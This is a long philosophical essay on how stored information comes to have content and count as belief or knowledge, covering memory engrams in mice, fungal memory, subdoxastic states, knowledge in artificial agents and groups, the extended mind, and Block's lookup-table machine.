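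But the rats used the information at the first opportunity, without having to learn a new way of reading it, so the experiment does not show that they had content they were unable to use. A usability theory therefore allows that the record had content from the beginning. Millikan's theory allows this too, if rats inherited a system whose function is to record the layout of places for later journeys. The unfed rats may also have been using the information. Their errors fell a little too, perhaps because reaching the end got them out of the maze.

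### What does a memory trace hold before anyone remembers?

People can go decades without thinking of an event and then recall it in detail. In *Remembering* (1966), the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argue that this requires a trace, a lasting state left by the experience. To remember an event, a person must have experienced it and must now represent it, and the trace must help to produce that representation. A roundabout causal link is not enough. If a man tells a friend about an accident, forgets it completely and later learns about it from the friend, his experience is among the causes of what he now believes, but he does not remember the accident.

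Martin and Deutscher also describe a painter who paints a farmyard he thinks he has invented. His parents recognise it as a place he saw once as a child. Martin and Deutscher conclude that he is remembering it, although he doesn't believe he is. To explain how such details survive, they suggest that a trace is a *structural analogue* of the experience, with at least as many features as there are details the person can give, much as the groove of a gramophone record has features corresponding to those of the music.

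On Martin and Deutscher's theory, a memory trace keeps its structure even during years when nothing uses it. This fits Cummins's view of content but does not require that view. A groove can preserve a tune without representing the tune to the gramophone. Martin and Deutscher's conditions concern what the trace preserves and causes, so a teleosemanticist could accept all of them.

Randy Gallistel and Adam Philip King make stronger claims about the trace in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), arguing that the brain must store facts as physical symbols that later computations can read and combine with other facts. They doubt that changes in the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, could store facts this way, because a connection's present strength reflects many past events and the brain can't recover the separate facts from it. Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005)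 describes the arrangement they oppose, *superpositional storage*, in which one network of synapses holds several pieces of knowledge that the system isn't using at the time. If memory works like that, no separate part of the network corresponds to each memory, and it is less clear which vehicle is supposed to have the content.

Food-hoarding birds make a good case for a readable memory, because they sometimes need a stored fact for a purpose that arose later. Clayton, Yu and Dickinson (2003) studied western scrub jays, which hide crickets and other food. The birds had learned how many days a hidden cricket stays fresh. After the jays had hidden crickets, but before they could look for them, the experimenters gave them new evidence about how quickly crickets decay, and the jays reversed their preferences about whether to search for them. They had therefore combined what they remembered about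 hiding the food with something they learned later, which shows that the earlier record was flexible. But hoarders presumably evolved such memories in order to recover food, so the records had a function before the new evidence arrived.

Gallistel ties representation to use. Shea explains that in *The Organization of Learning* (1990), Gallistel requires a "functioning" isomorphism, a correspondence that the brain exploits to solve problems about the world. Shea thinks this requirement is too permissive because it lets an interpretive code create the correspondence. A look-up table could then qualify by assigning a suitable reaction to each symbol. The reactions would resemble one another in orderly ways, even though no relation between the symbols themselves made any difference. For Shea, a system exploits a correspondence only if the relation between its vehicles exists independently of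 how the system reacts to them.

Other philosophers deny that traces have content at all. In *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), Hutto and Myin apply their general scepticism about natural content to memory. They accept that experience leaves lasting changes in the brain that make remembering possible, but they think content enters only when someone represents the past, for example by telling a story about it. Markus Werning reaches a similar conclusion about traces in *Predicting the Past from Minimal Traces* (2020). He keeps Martin and Deutscher's causal link between experience and remembering but drops the stored representation. On his account, a *minimal trace* influences the brain as it constructs a scene, and general knowledge supplies much of the rest.

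It is fair to ask how such a trace gets arbitrary details right. Suppose a witness remembers that a stranger's coat was green. If her general knowledge leaves eight colours equally likely, and she would reliably have remembered whichever one she saw, then the trace must supply

log₂ 8 = 3 bits

of information about the colour. It cannot be so minimal that it would have been the same whatever the stranger wore. Werning could accept this, since carrying information is not the same as having content. His disagreement with Gallistel and King would then be partly about how much detail the brain stores, which neuroscientists can investigate, and partly about whether stored detail is content before anyone remembers it.

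### Silent engrams in mice

Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, studied memory traces that mice could not retrieve. They used mice in which neurons active during a chosen period would start to make a light-sensitive protein. They labelled cells this way in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, while the mice received foot shocks in a particular chamber. Immediately afterwards, they injected some of the mice with anisomycin, a drug that blocks the production of new proteins and so disrupts the formation of lasting memories. The other mice received salt water.

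A day later the researchers put the mice back in the chamber. The mice given salt water often froze, as frightened mice do, and those given the drug froze much less. The next day the researchers put the mice in a different chamber and shone blue light on the labelled cells 20 times a second, in three-minute periods that alternated with periods without light. This time both groups froze to a similar extent during the light.

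The team also found that, in the mice without amnesia, the labelled cells had stronger synapses than their neighbours and more dendritic spines, the tiny projections on which many synapses form. The amnesic mice lacked these differences, but their labelled cells in one region still connected preferentially to labelled cells in the next. The researchers concluded that the pattern of connections stores the memory, and that stronger synapses allow natural cues to reach it.

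Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017) call such traces *silent engrams* in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*. They found that light could still produce recall eight days after training, though weaker light produced only partial recall. Blocking the connections from the labelled cells to cells downstream prevented this recall, but blocking the connections from cells upstream did not. When the researchers made the labelled cells produce more of an enzyme that increases the number of spines, the chamber alone frightened the mice again.

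Silent engrams also appear in animals that have not had the drug. Roy and colleagues reported in 2016 that light could bring back memories in mouse models of early Alzheimer's disease. Guskjolen and colleagues (2018) labelled cells in infant mice, which normally forget such training quickly, and used light to recover the memory up to three months later.

A silent engram is close to the example Cummins and colleagues need, because it seems to keep its content although natural cues cannot retrieve it. This is a serious problem for theories that require present use or even present usability, unless they count a trace that can be activated only with a laser as usable by the mouse. It is less of a problem for teleosemantics, since a function can outlast the ability to perform it. If the mouse's memory system has the function of making the mouse afraid in places where it has suffered shocks, a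 trace laid down by that system can have content that the mouse cannot use.

The successful stimulation shows that activity in these cells can still cause freezing, but not whether the trace had content in the meantime. Shining light on just any labelled cells would probably not have the same effect. In an earlier experiment, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) labelled cells in mice that had received no shocks, and light did not make those mice freeze. But freezing is too crude a measure to show whether an amnesic mouse recalls the chamber under the light or merely becomes afraid because the labelled cells still connect to others that produce fear.

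Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) provide better evidence that such cells can stand for a place. They labelled cells that were active while mice explored a harmless chamber, then activated those cells with light while shocking the mice in a different chamber. The mice were later afraid in the harmless chamber. Activating the cells seems to have had the same effect as being in that chamber during the shocks. These mice did not have amnesia, however, so the result cannot show what a silent trace represents.

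Even clear evidence that amnesic mice recall the chamber under the light would not settle the philosophical question. Werning could say that the light triggers the construction of a scene, which is the first thing to have content. Cummins could say that the light gives the mouse access to content that the trace had all along. Both would predict the same freezing. The experiments do rule out the theory that this kind of amnesia always destroys the trace, leaving nothing to have content.

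### Memory in fungi

If remembering doesn't require stored content, an organism might have memory without representing anything. Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, argues that fungi have this kind of memory. Many fungi grow as a *mycelium*, a network of thin filaments that spreads through soil or wood with no brain or other central control.

Her main example is an experiment by Fukasawa, Savoury and Boddy (2020). They let a wood-rotting fungus grow out of a block of wood until it reached and colonised a second piece. Then they moved the original block to fresh soil, away from the second piece. The fungus grew out again mainly from the side that had faced the second piece. Other fungi respond to past stress. In one study, researchers warmed 19 species of soil fungi to 35°C and later to 40°C. Eight grew better at 40°C than they did without the earlier warming, and in some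 fast-growing species half the benefit had faded after about five or six hours.

For Šekrst, memory is a lasting change that helps an organism regulate its own behaviour to stay within the conditions it needs to survive. A bent branch retains a trace of past forces, but it does not count as memory because the bend does nothing to keep the tree alive. She denies that memory in this sense involves representation, because no part of the fungus corresponds to a map of its surroundings. The fungus has only become more inclined to grow in a direction that once benefited it.

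Tree rings and silent engrams raise the question of whether there can be content without use. The fungus seems to use the effects of its past, yet Šekrst still finds no content. But teleosemantics doesn't require a map. If fungi evolved to grow back towards wood they had already found, then the uneven state of the block has a function that it can fulfil only when there is wood on that side. Millikan could say that the state represents wood in that direction and became false when the researchers moved the block. Šekrst would say that the change once served the fungus well and no longer does, but was never true or false.

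The experiment may not support either description. Šekrst warns that, to her knowledge, nobody has independently replicated it, and that the block may simply have had more living fragments of fungus on the side that had faced the food. She would still count this as memory, because she takes memory to be a lasting structural bias towards past resources. But on a teleosemantic account, the block would represent nothing if the extra fragments were just left over from earlier growth and fungi did not evolve to leave them there as a guide. The uneven regrowth would then be a side effect, like the thumping of a heart.

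## How much use do belief and knowledge require?

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief*, a belief is the attitude we have when we regard something as true, and it typically disposes us to act as if it were true. Many states seem to represent something without being beliefs. A woman who puts her cup on a table believes that there is a table in front of her, but she may have no beliefs about the edges that cells in her visual cortex respond to. If those cells represent edges, belief must require more than content, and a common proposal is that it requires a wider range of uses.

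Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, uses *subdoxastic* for states that help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. One of his examples comes from the psychologist Bela Julesz, who showed each of a person's eyes a random pattern of black and white dots on a 100-by-100 grid. If the two patterns were identical, the person saw no depth. If Julesz shifted a block of dots sideways in one pattern, the block seemed to lie in front of or behind the other dots. Some state in the visual system must have registered the shift, but people could report only the apparent depth. In another of his examples, speakers can tell whether a new sentence is grammatical, but most can't state the rules of grammar. Stich doubts that the brain literally stores such rules, but he assumes for the sake of argument that it does.

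### Beliefs combine with other beliefs

Stich thinks beliefs differ from these states in two ways. People can normally become aware of their beliefs and report them. Beliefs are also *inferentially integrated*, or in his phrase "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that, given suitable other beliefs, almost any belief can help lead to almost any other.

Suppose a woman's language system stores a rule of grammar, and she comes to believe that if this rule is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule does not combine with what she believes. A linguist who *believes* the rule, even wrongly, probably will draw the conclusion. Information also does not pass easily from beliefs to such systems. A trusted friend could convince someone that a dot lies further towards the nose on one retina than on the other, but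 this would not put her visual system into the state that normally registers such a difference.

Gareth Evans drew a similar distinction in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). He compared a rat that avoids a food after it has made the rat ill with a person who believes that the food is poisonous. The rat's state only makes it avoid the food, while the person can also warn a friend or feed some to an enemy, depending on what else he believes and wants. For Evans, a belief serves many projects, whereas the information in a language system serves only one. According to Wright's *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project* (1986), Evans thought that what speakers tacitly know about meaning consists of dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean.

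These dispositions can still have a definite structure. Evans imagined a language of ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. A speaker might have learned 100 separate meanings, or she might have one state for each word, 20 in all. If she has 20 states, an injury that destroys the state for one name will leave her unable to understand ten sentences, and learning a new name will let her understand ten more. So there can be evidence that a speaker has a state for each word even if none of these states is a belief. She uses these states whenever anyone talks to her, but she doesn't use them in a variety of ways.

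Gilbert Harman preferred to call such states beliefs. He argued that people use them in perception as they use beliefs in inference, and he extended this claim back to the stimulation of the retina. But he had trouble saying what these beliefs were about, since most people know nothing about their retinas. Stich accepts that perception may involve inference but rejects the principle that only beliefs can take part in inference. He points out that if we called all these states beliefs, we would need a new word for the ones that combine freely with one another. That seems right, because the states would still differ in what they can do.

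A state could have one of the two marks of belief without the other. A blog post that shares Stich's title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes someone who can bring a principle of syntax to mind and is disposed to judge it true, but does not combine it with her other beliefs. Her state would be open to report but not integrated. Integration matters more for the question of use, since a person might report a sentence the way the traveller first repeated her foreign phrase. But even clear cases of belief are integrated to different degrees. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that states meet the standard of integration only imperfectly, whether or not people express them in words.

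### Ascribing knowledge to predict action

Allen Newell, whose definition of designation Ramsey criticised, avoided asking how states combine inside an agent. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell 1980) starts from the observation that a data structure can do nothing by itself. A data structure represents something because of all the procedures that process it, and a system has the knowledge in that structure only if it can use that knowledge.

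Engineers can describe one computer as a set of circuits, as logic or as a program, and each description makes sense without the ones below it. Newell proposed a further level above the program, the *knowledge level*, at which an observer describes an agent by its goals, its possible actions and what it knows. The observer then predicts the agent's behaviour using one law, the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action. Knowledge is whatever the observer has to ascribe to the agent for these predictions to match its behaviour, so two machines with entirely different memories can know the same things.

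If the traveller wants to get home but ignores the dockhand's shout, on this approach she does not yet know when the last ferry leaves. But a single action is weak evidence of what she knows, because it also depends on what she wants, so any claim about what she knows has to fit her actions across many situations and goals.

Newell's principle predicts too much when working out an answer takes effort. He discusses whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard that has lost two opposite corners. They can't, because every domino must cover one square of each colour, and opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Anyone who knows what a chessboard and a domino are has all the facts she needs to see this, yet many people would start by trying out arrangements, and may never finish.

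*Belief and Incompleteness* gives a similar example of two imaginary programs that decide not to play chess because they assume that anyone who knows the rules must know whether White can force a win. The knowledge level is therefore more useful for describing what an agent could achieve with its information than for predicting what it will achieve in a limited time.

### What does an online shop know?

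Lawyers have a practical reason to ask what a machine knows, because the law sometimes treats what an agent knows as known to the person or company it acts for. Chopra and White (2005), in *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, address both questions. Chopra, in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, sets out their analysis. An artificial agent knows a proposition if and only if:

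1. the proposition is true;
2. the agent has ready access to the information in it;
3. the agent can use that information to fulfil its functional role; and
4. the agent gained access to it through a reliable cognitive process.

In Chopra's example, Amazon's website knows his address if the address is correct, the site can find it quickly, the site can use it to send him books, and sound software recorded it from the form he filled in. The site would fail the second condition if finding the address required an impossibly long computation, and the fourth if a bug had put the right address in his record by luck.

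The third condition requires more than algorithmic knowledge, which requires only that the agent can compute an answer. But the agent need not have used the information, so the shop can know a new customer's address before it has sent her anything.

The weak point is "functional role", which brings back the problem of the tape recorder. A search engine's role is to return pages that match a query. If it retrieves a true page about ferries and the other conditions hold, it knows when the last ferry leaves in the same sense that the shop knows an address. This may not matter for some legal purposes. Chopra and White (2007) argue that when software reads someone's email, what matters for privacy is what the software is able and empowered to do with the information. But if a search engine can meet their conditions, those conditions can't separate use from mere retrieval unless we already have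 a reason to count some roles and not others.

The four conditions are also much weaker than Stich's requirements for belief. The shop's record can meet them even if the shop uses it only for deliveries and bills. A speaker's language system could also meet them for a rule of grammar that, on Stich's view, the speaker does not believe.

### One fact, several tasks

Most people can spell "dreamt", but many can't say whether any English word ends in "mt". Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use this puzzle to argue that to explain what people do, we have to specify both what information they have and when each piece is available. They follow Robert Stalnaker, who pointed out that the information people hold can be accessible for some purposes and not for others.

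Elga and Rayo record this in an *access table*. Each row pairs a task, or "elicitation condition", with the information that a person can immediately draw on for it. For someone stuck on the puzzle, part of the table might look like this:

| Task | Information available for the task |
|---|---|
| Say which two letters "dreamt" ends in | "Dreamt" ends in "mt" |
| Judge whether "dreamt" is an English word that ends in "mt" | "Dreamt" is an English word that ends in "mt" |
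| Give an English word that ends in "mt" | Nothing relevant |

When she finally thinks of "dreamt", only the last row changes. Elga and Rayo doubt that she has acquired any new information. If a friend had told her the answer, she might fairly have said she already knew it.

Their table applies something like Newell's principle to one task at a time. A person should act to satisfy her desires, given the information in the row for her present situation. Elga and Rayo's later version of the theory, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), replaces the information in each row with a set of degrees of belief so that the theory can also handle uncertainty.

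It is hard to do without the table's rows and simply say what people believe. Elga and Rayo's character Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, in apartment 23-H. He can say which apartment she lives in when given her name, but he can't produce her name when given the apartment. If believing that Ogden lives in 23-H means being able to answer both questions, he doesn't believe it, and we can't explain why he answers one of them correctly. We could say instead that he has a memory that becomes a belief only when he recalls it. But we would then have to specify which cues make him recall it, which is what the rows already do.

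The tasks can differ in how a person answers as well as in what she is asked. Psychologists have studied a patient, known as D.F., who could use the angle of a slot to guide one kind of action but not others. She turned a card correctly when she reached out to post it through the slot, but she could not describe the slot's angle or demonstrate it with her hand.

Elga and Rayo propose, as a rule of thumb, that we should ascribe a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with that belief. They reject the weaker suggestion that a person believes whatever she can access for at least one task. D.F.'s one row seems too little for us to say that she believes the slot is diagonal. The person stuck on the puzzle has a much stronger claim to belief. Suppose she has bet that no English word ends in "mt". She won't infer that she has lost, even though she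 knows how "dreamt" is spelled, which makes her look like the woman with the unbelieved rule of grammar. But if someone says "dreamt" aloud, she will see at once that she owes the money. Hearing the rule of grammar would not have this effect on the other woman, because she would not recognise it as something she already accepted. So the failure to draw one inference does not show that a state is subdoxastic, as long as a suitable reminder would let it combine with the person's other beliefs.

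Access tables leave open how the brain makes information available. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison from Rohit Parikh: a customer who wants a book quickly may not care whether the seller takes it from a shelf or prints it on demand. Leaving this open is convenient for predicting behaviour, but it means a table can't show whether a person has stored a fact or worked it out on the spot. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, think a theory of belief should go further, and take beliefs to be relations to structured mental representations, not just patterns of behaviour. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* likewise distinguishes dividing a mind into several informational states from another approach to limited access. People may fail the "mt" puzzle simply because they search for words by how they begin. That explanation requires only a single store of words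 and an awkward way of searching it, not a divided mind.

### Otto's notebook

If belief depends on how information guides action, the information may not have to be inside the head, as Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their character Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers claimed that the notebook entry plays the role for Otto that memory plays for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

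They meant only some books to count. Hiller and Randall (2023), in *Group Dispositional Belief, Information Possession, and "Epistemic Explosion"*, list the conditions that Clark later gave: the person uses the resource consistently, the resource and its information are readily accessible, and the person automatically endorses whatever he gets from it. Clark has distanced himself from an earlier condition, that the person must have endorsed the information in the past.

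Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that the ink in the notebook has only *derived* content. It stands for an address because English speakers have conventions for reading it. In their view, cognitive states must have some content that does not depend on conventions. Adams and Aizawa also accuse defenders of the extended mind of confusing what affects a cognitive process with what is part of it.

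Clark has replied that some thoughts contain conventional elements too, as when someone pictures overlapping circles to reason about sets. Defenders of use-based theories might add that Otto wrote the entry to guide his later walks, so his own use of it may give it content. But he can use it only by reading and understanding it, which requires states that already have content, whereas Inga doesn't have to read her memory trace. Adams and Aizawa therefore seem to have found a real difference, though it concerns where the entry's content comes from. Clark and Chalmers could accept it and still base their case on what the entry does.

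Stich's standard tests that more directly. Suppose a radio announcer says that 53rd Street has flooded. Inga may realise at once that she can't get to the museum. Otto won't, unless something makes him look up the museum. He can use his entry to find out where the museum is, but not to work out which places he can't reach when 53rd Street is closed. This counts against calling the entry a belief, but not decisively, since Jack's memory of his neighbour also works in only one direction. It would take many more gaps like this to rule out belief, and the notebook probably has them.

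Hiller and Randall describe Otto's case differently, comparing him with two tourists, DeAndre and Jenny. DeAndre finds the museum's address and reads it out, Jenny writes it in a notebook, and they follow the notebook together. Hiller and Randall say that the pair and their notebook know the address as a group, and that Otto and his notebook are a group with one person in it. On their view, Otto alone does not know where the museum is when he isn't looking at the page. This avoids making the notebook part of Otto's mind, but it requires one-person groups, which other philosophers reject.

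### A phone that can look up any fact

Clark also supplied an example that Chopra uses to support his analysis. A passer-by asks, "Do you know the time?", and a man answers "Yes" while reaching for his phone. Chopra takes this to show that people readily ascribe knowledge when information is easily accessible and usable. But the man might just mean that he can find out. If his answer is literally true, it is hard to deny that he also knows millions of other things, because his phone gives him ready access to true statements about them that he could use, from a fairly reliable source. He would know the population of every town in Peru, even though he has never heard of most of them. Philosophers call this problem *cognitive bloat*.

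Hiller and Randall (2023), in *Pluralism About Group Knowledge*, distinguish three conditions, drawing partly on Rik Peels. A person has a *dormant* belief if she once learned something, is not thinking about it now and can recall it. She has a *tacit* belief if she has never considered something but could very easily infer it, as most people could infer that Jakarta is bigger than a breadbox. The phone's owner has neither kind of belief about the towns in Peru, only a *disposition to form* beliefs about them. Similarly, someone in a windowless room is disposed to believe that it is raining if she goes outside and gets wet, but she does not believe it yet.

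Hiller and Randall hold that a dormant belief need not be easy to reach, since a person may need a long time and an odd reminder to recall something she has known for years. They do require tacit beliefs to be easy to reach, because no storage makes up for slow access. If a group of mathematicians takes three years to prove a theorem, they did not believe the proof in the first week, even though they already had what they needed to find it. Hiller and Randall's view of dormant beliefs conflicts with Chopra and White's second condition, which would deny knowledge to anyone whose memory was slow enough.

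Jesper Kallestrup tested Hiller and Randall's position with the example of a "Wikipedia Society" that uses its devices to gather as much as it can from Wikipedia. Hiller and Randall say the society does not know everything there, because the information is not its own. But they think it would know what was in Wikipedia if it kept a downloaded copy of the whole site on a computer at its headquarters and could retrieve and use the information at least sometimes. Kallestrup thinks that even then the society would be merely disposed to believe the information.

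Hiller and Randall admit that the distinction is awkward for them, because they define knowledge by its function and the two societies would answer the same questions in much the same way. They tentatively suggest that the online society plays a part in a larger group, made up of Wikipedia's writers, editors and readers, and that this group has the knowledge.

A simpler difference may help them. Suppose the museum moves, and an editor corrects Wikipedia that night. The society with the download has the wrong address and will send visitors there until someone updates its copy. The society that relies on the internet has no wrong address to correct. A dormant belief can become false while nobody is thinking about it, but a disposition to believe whatever a page turns out to contain has no content of its own that could become false. By this test, the entry in Otto's notebook resembles a dormant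 belief and the phone's connection to the internet does not. This doesn't show that the notebook entry *is* a belief, since an old guidebook in a library can become false too.

### An archive open to a group's members

Storage is not always enough for a group either. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, discuss a clue in a long-buried police record. Any officer may open the archive, but the police consult it only when a particular need arises. Hiller and Randall think that the police do not know about the clue, but that the scientific community may still know a fact in an old scientific journal that nobody alive remembers. Researchers routinely search indexes of old articles, and science depends on this practice, whereas police work does not depend on routinely searching old files. People who had the same journals but no such practice would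 merely be disposed to believe what was in them.

So the members' access to information is neither sufficient nor necessary for the group to know it. Hiller and Randall imagine 1,000 people who each memorise a different 1,000 digits of pi, with a list of their names in the order of their digits. Together they might know the first million digits, which none of them could memorise alone. If someone destroyed the list, the group would lose this knowledge, even if no member noticed.

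Jennifer Lackey has challenged such claims with a case about a missing boy. One police officer knows that he is missing, another knows that he left home in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt, and a third has seen a boy his age in one walking with a man in the park. Nobody has put these facts together. Hiller and Randall agree that the police do not know that the boy in the park was probably the missing boy. But they think the police would know it if a central computer had combined the officers' reports and printed the result, even if nobody had read the printout. If the computer had broken down, the police would not know, although every officer's mind would be the same in both cases.

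Lackey's strongest objection is that information a group has stored may make no difference to how the group acts. In her example, members of a United Nations commission enter data into a computer, which works out that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and sends this result to a newspaper. No member has seen it. If the commission then voted on funding for programmes for Latinos, she argues, its members would vote no, because they have no evidence of an increase. It is hard to see how the commission can know something that doesn't affect its vote. Hiller and Randall reply that polling the members is the wrong way to use this knowledge, just as a person who must answer before she can think may fail to use what she knows. The commission could have arranged in advance for its vote to follow the computer's result.

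It could have, but in Lackey's example it did not. The commission's access table has one useful row, for informing the newspaper, and an empty row for deciding how to vote. A person with such a table would resemble D.F., who could post the card but not describe the slot. If that is too little for belief in her case, we should not say that the commission believes the birth rate is rising just because it sends the press an automatic message.

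## Can behaviour show that information is used and not just retrieved?

The United Nations commission's behaviour shows that it doesn't use the information its computer retrieves, because its members vote as if the computer had found nothing. But a system might store a suitable answer for every occasion on which anyone could check. The philosopher Ned Block describes such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which at least one party's remarks are sensible. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the interrogator answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. In a version that needs less storage, the programmers write a branching tree with one reply to each thing the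 interrogator might say at each point.

Block describes a machine that responds sensibly to whatever anyone types, provided its programmers do their job well. He still thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all the replies and the machine only looks them up. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

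Block was writing about intelligence, but his machine raises the same difficulty for judging use from behaviour. If someone asks it when the last ferry leaves, it types "At six". If someone else writes at ten to six from a hotel twenty minutes' walk from the quay, it advises her to stay the night. Both replies are right. The programmers used what they knew about the ferry to write both, but the machine found them in separate entries, and the entry about six o'clock had no effect on the advice.

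### Same answers, different computation

A mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs, and different procedures can compute the same function. For example, one device might add whole numbers from 0 to 99 by looking up each sum in a table of 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. Another might add the units, carry if necessary and add the tens. Their outputs agree for every pair in the range:

table(x, y) = program(x, y)

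A table of stored sums and a program that adds column by column give the same answers for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, but damage affects them differently. If we erase the table's entry for 47 + 38, it loses one sum. If we disable the program's step that carries from units to tens, it gets 4,500 of the 10,000 sums wrong, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of unit digits add up to 10 or more. The two also differ in what they need to handle larger numbers. For numbers up to 999, the table needs a million entries, while the program only has to repeat its steps for one more column.

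Block's machine is harder to catch because its table already covers everything that anyone could type within the hour.

### How large would the table be?

Block considers the objection that his machine could never exist. He starts from an estimate that English has 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical 20-word sentences and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

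The tree is smaller because it contains only one reply to each remark, so only the interrogator's choices multiply. To answer the interrogator's *k*th remark, it needs

(10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>k</sup> = 10<sup>15k</sup>

replies. At 100 bytes each, the replies to a single opening remark would take up 10<sup>17</sup> bytes, or 100 petabytes, which a large data centre could hold. The replies to a second remark would need 10<sup>32</sup> bytes, far more than all the digital storage in the world. By the sixth remark, the tree would need more replies than there are atoms in the observable universe.

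McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows the interrogator 500 characters per turn. He estimates that this permits about 3.3 × 10<sup>367</sup> possible remarks, even if the interrogator has to use mostly common words. The observable universe contains only about 2 × 10<sup>185</sup> cubic Planck lengths, each vastly smaller than an atom.

Block replies that his argument needs only a logically possible machine. He is attacking the view that intelligence *is* the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable exception refutes a claim about what something is. His opponents could add that an intelligent system must avoid this explosive growth, but that would concede his point, because it is a condition on internal processing. His argument seems right, and it applies to use as well. If a table could give all the right responses, giving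 them is not enough to count as using information.

Other philosophers resist Block's conclusion. Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. McDermott thinks the table might be intelligent, since an automatic procedure could derive it from a working computer model of a human mind, which would make it an "optimized" version of the same program. But even if this conversion preserved the program's intelligence, it need not preserve its use of a particular stored fact. For example, a program that looks up the ferry's departure time in a single record can be converted into a table that has thousands of separate replies depending on that time but no record of it.

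The size of the table matters much more to someone studying an actual animal or machine, whose memory is limited. Suppose a table contains the right answers to half the questions an investigator might ask, and the system gets the rest wrong. The probability that it answers all 20 of 20 randomly chosen questions correctly is 0.5<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. So behaviour can be strong evidence against a plain table, though not proof. It is weaker evidence against a *shortcut*, a simple rule that usually gives the right answer without keeping track of what the question is about.

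Block suggests that a smaller table with a "bag of tricks" might do as well as most people. In McDermott's example of such a trick, an interrogator says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A pure table needs a separate branch for each name he could have given, but a program can manage with one branch if it stores the name and inserts it when needed. That single stored state then guides everything the program later says about the interrogator's name. The trick saves space by replacing many ready-made answers with one piece of information that the program uses. This is a good reason to expect that a system with a small memory and a wide range of abilities uses at least some of what it stores.

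### Brandom's parrot

A system can respond reliably to something and still do very little with the information. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), the philosopher Robert Brandom compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to say "That's red" in front of red things. The parrot may be just as accurate, but the person also knows that red things are coloured and not green, and that scarlet things are red. The parrot draws no such inferences, and it doesn't treat anything as a reason for or against saying "red".

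Brandom concludes that the parrot does not apply the concept *red*. In his view, a speaker who calls something red commits herself to whatever follows from that claim, and others can ask her to justify it. His view resembles Stich's requirement that beliefs combine freely with other beliefs, but Brandom makes inference a condition of having any conceptual content.

Brandom's standard seems too high for content in general. Suppose the parrot also picks red fruit when it is hungry and avoids it when the fruit has made it ill. The state that makes it say "red" might guide several kinds of behaviour, and teleosemanticists could say that this state represents red things even though the parrot gives no reasons. His contrast is still useful because it shows where to look for more than a trained response. However, a trainer could also teach the parrot to say "coloured" whenever it hears "red", so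 an investigator has to look for consequences that nobody has taught the parrot one by one.

### Four behavioural tests

If a system uses a stored fact, changing its other information or its goals should change what it does with that fact. Investigators can test for this in several ways.

Investigators can ask for new combinations of stored facts. A hotel clerk might know the departure times of 200 ferries and the walking times from 200 hotels to the quay. From these 400 facts, she can work out whether a guest who leaves a given hotel at noon will catch a given ferry. A full table of ready-made answers would need 200 × 200 = 40,000 entries just for noon departures from the hotels. Even an incomplete table could pass the test if it happened to contain the combinations the investigator chose. A shortcut such as "say no if the ferry leaves within fifteen minutes" would also succeed quite often,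 so a good test has to include a hotel beside the quay, where that rule can give the wrong answer.

Researchers can test *inference from the stored item*, as Brandom's contrast suggests. Someone who knows that the last ferry leaves at six should conclude that there is no ferry at seven. But a system could also get this conclusion from a table, or from a shortcut that depends only on the wording. *Representation in large language models* describes an example from McCoy and colleagues (2019), who found that BERT, an early language model, relied on a rule that one sentence follows from another if it uses only words from that sentence. By this rule, "the ferry passed the tug" implies "the tug passed the ferry". BERT did well on common tests of inference because the rule usually gave the right answer.

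Tolman and Honzik's experiment on latent learning relies on a *changed goal*. If the traveller decides to stay, she should no longer run to the quay. But a richer table could contain a response for each goal, and a general search method could work without stored knowledge of the route. In an example from *Representation in large language models*, Maha is driving home along a familiar route when her partner asks her to fetch the children from school, which she has never reached from there. She may have a map in her head, but she could also try every road or follow a habit of turning right that happens to lead there. An investigator who knows only that she arrived can't tell which she did. Timing would help, since a driver who tries every road will usually take much longer than one with a map.

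The remaining test is whether *revision spreads to related judgements*. If the traveller hears that the last ferry now leaves at five, she should also change her plans for dinner and warn a friend who intended to catch it at six. Programmers who foresaw the announcement could have stored all these changes in a lookup table. A shortcut that replaced every "six" with "five" would also move a restaurant booking that has nothing to do with the ferry, so the test has to check that unrelated judgements stay the same.

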